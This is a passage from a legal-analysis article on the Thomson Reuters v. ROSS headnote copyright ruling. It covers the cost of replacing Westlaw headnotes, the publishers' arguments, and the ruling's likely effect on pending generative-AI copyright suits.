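ROSS's figures suggest that a search engine needs relatively few headnotes. Brinsa recounts that ROSS told the panel it had taken 0.08 percent of West's 28 million. ROSS paid LegalEase about $40 a memo, and starting from West's headnotes saved the drafters time. If writing the questions directly from opinions had doubled the price, ROSS would have needed another million dollars. That is a serious cost for a start-up and perhaps prohibitive for a nonprofit, but it would not have kept a well-funded company out of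 the market.

A company that wants to show its users a headnote for every point in every opinion would have to spend much more. At $10 a note, far less than ROSS paid for a memo, matching West's collection would cost $280 million. Machine drafting may reduce that sharply, though someone still has to check the notes. Frank's concern is strongest for this kind of competitor, which also cannot count on buying a licence, because Thomson Reuters refused one to ROSS and the ruling does not require it to license anyone.

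The publishers respond that a headnote has value only because someone paid a lawyer to write it. RELX, which owns Lexis, and the Association of American Publishers both filed briefs supporting Thomson Reuters, according to the list kept by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Their economic point is fair, since a rival that copies the notes for free can charge less than the company that employs the editors. But the ruling protects that investment only in part. Much of a headnote's usefulness comes from its link to the right passage, and the court did not decide whether a competitor may copy the pairing of a point with a passage if it states the point in its own words.

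Free-law groups can still publish opinions and explain them, which is the more important freedom. They lose the shortcut of copying Westlaw's headnotes, and that loss matters most where a large back catalogue of notes is hard to replace. Frank's prediction that legal information will become more expensive is plausible for that market, but it depends on prices and new entrants, and neither side offered much evidence about them.

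Because the ruling leaves open whether verbatim headnotes are copyrightable, it also gives publishers an incentive to change the judge's wording. In three states and the Virgin Islands, copyright is now secure only for headnotes that depart from that wording. If an editor ignored West's guidelines and rewrote a clear sentence only to own the result, the headnote would be less reliable for the lawyers who pay for it.

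### What lawyers expect in other cases

Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the panel's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360. They mainly expect arguments over fair use. Rights holders plan to rely on the fair use half of the decision, as is clear from the title of Madigan's (2026) article for the Copyright Alliance, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

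The rulings on originality and merger will probably matter less in those lawsuits. Novelists, newspapers and record companies have brought many of them, and a defendant gains little by denying that a novel or a song is original. The film studios and record labels that backed Thomson Reuters on appeal did not need a ruling on headnotes to protect their films and recordings.

The copyrightability holding will matter more to owners of short, factual writing, such as abstracts of scientific papers, product descriptions and annotations to statutes. They can cite it to argue that condensing someone else's text can be creative even under strict house rules. Defendants can answer that a headnote writer chooses among the points in a long opinion, while the writer of a product description may be working only from a list of specifications.

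On merger, later defendants are likely to prefer accepting that a copyright exists and arguing that it covers little beyond the exact words, a defence suggested by Chauvet's remark about the limited ways to explain a doctrine. Outside the Third Circuit, a defendant may also go further and ask the court to reject the panel's view of merger, as the Authors Alliance wants.
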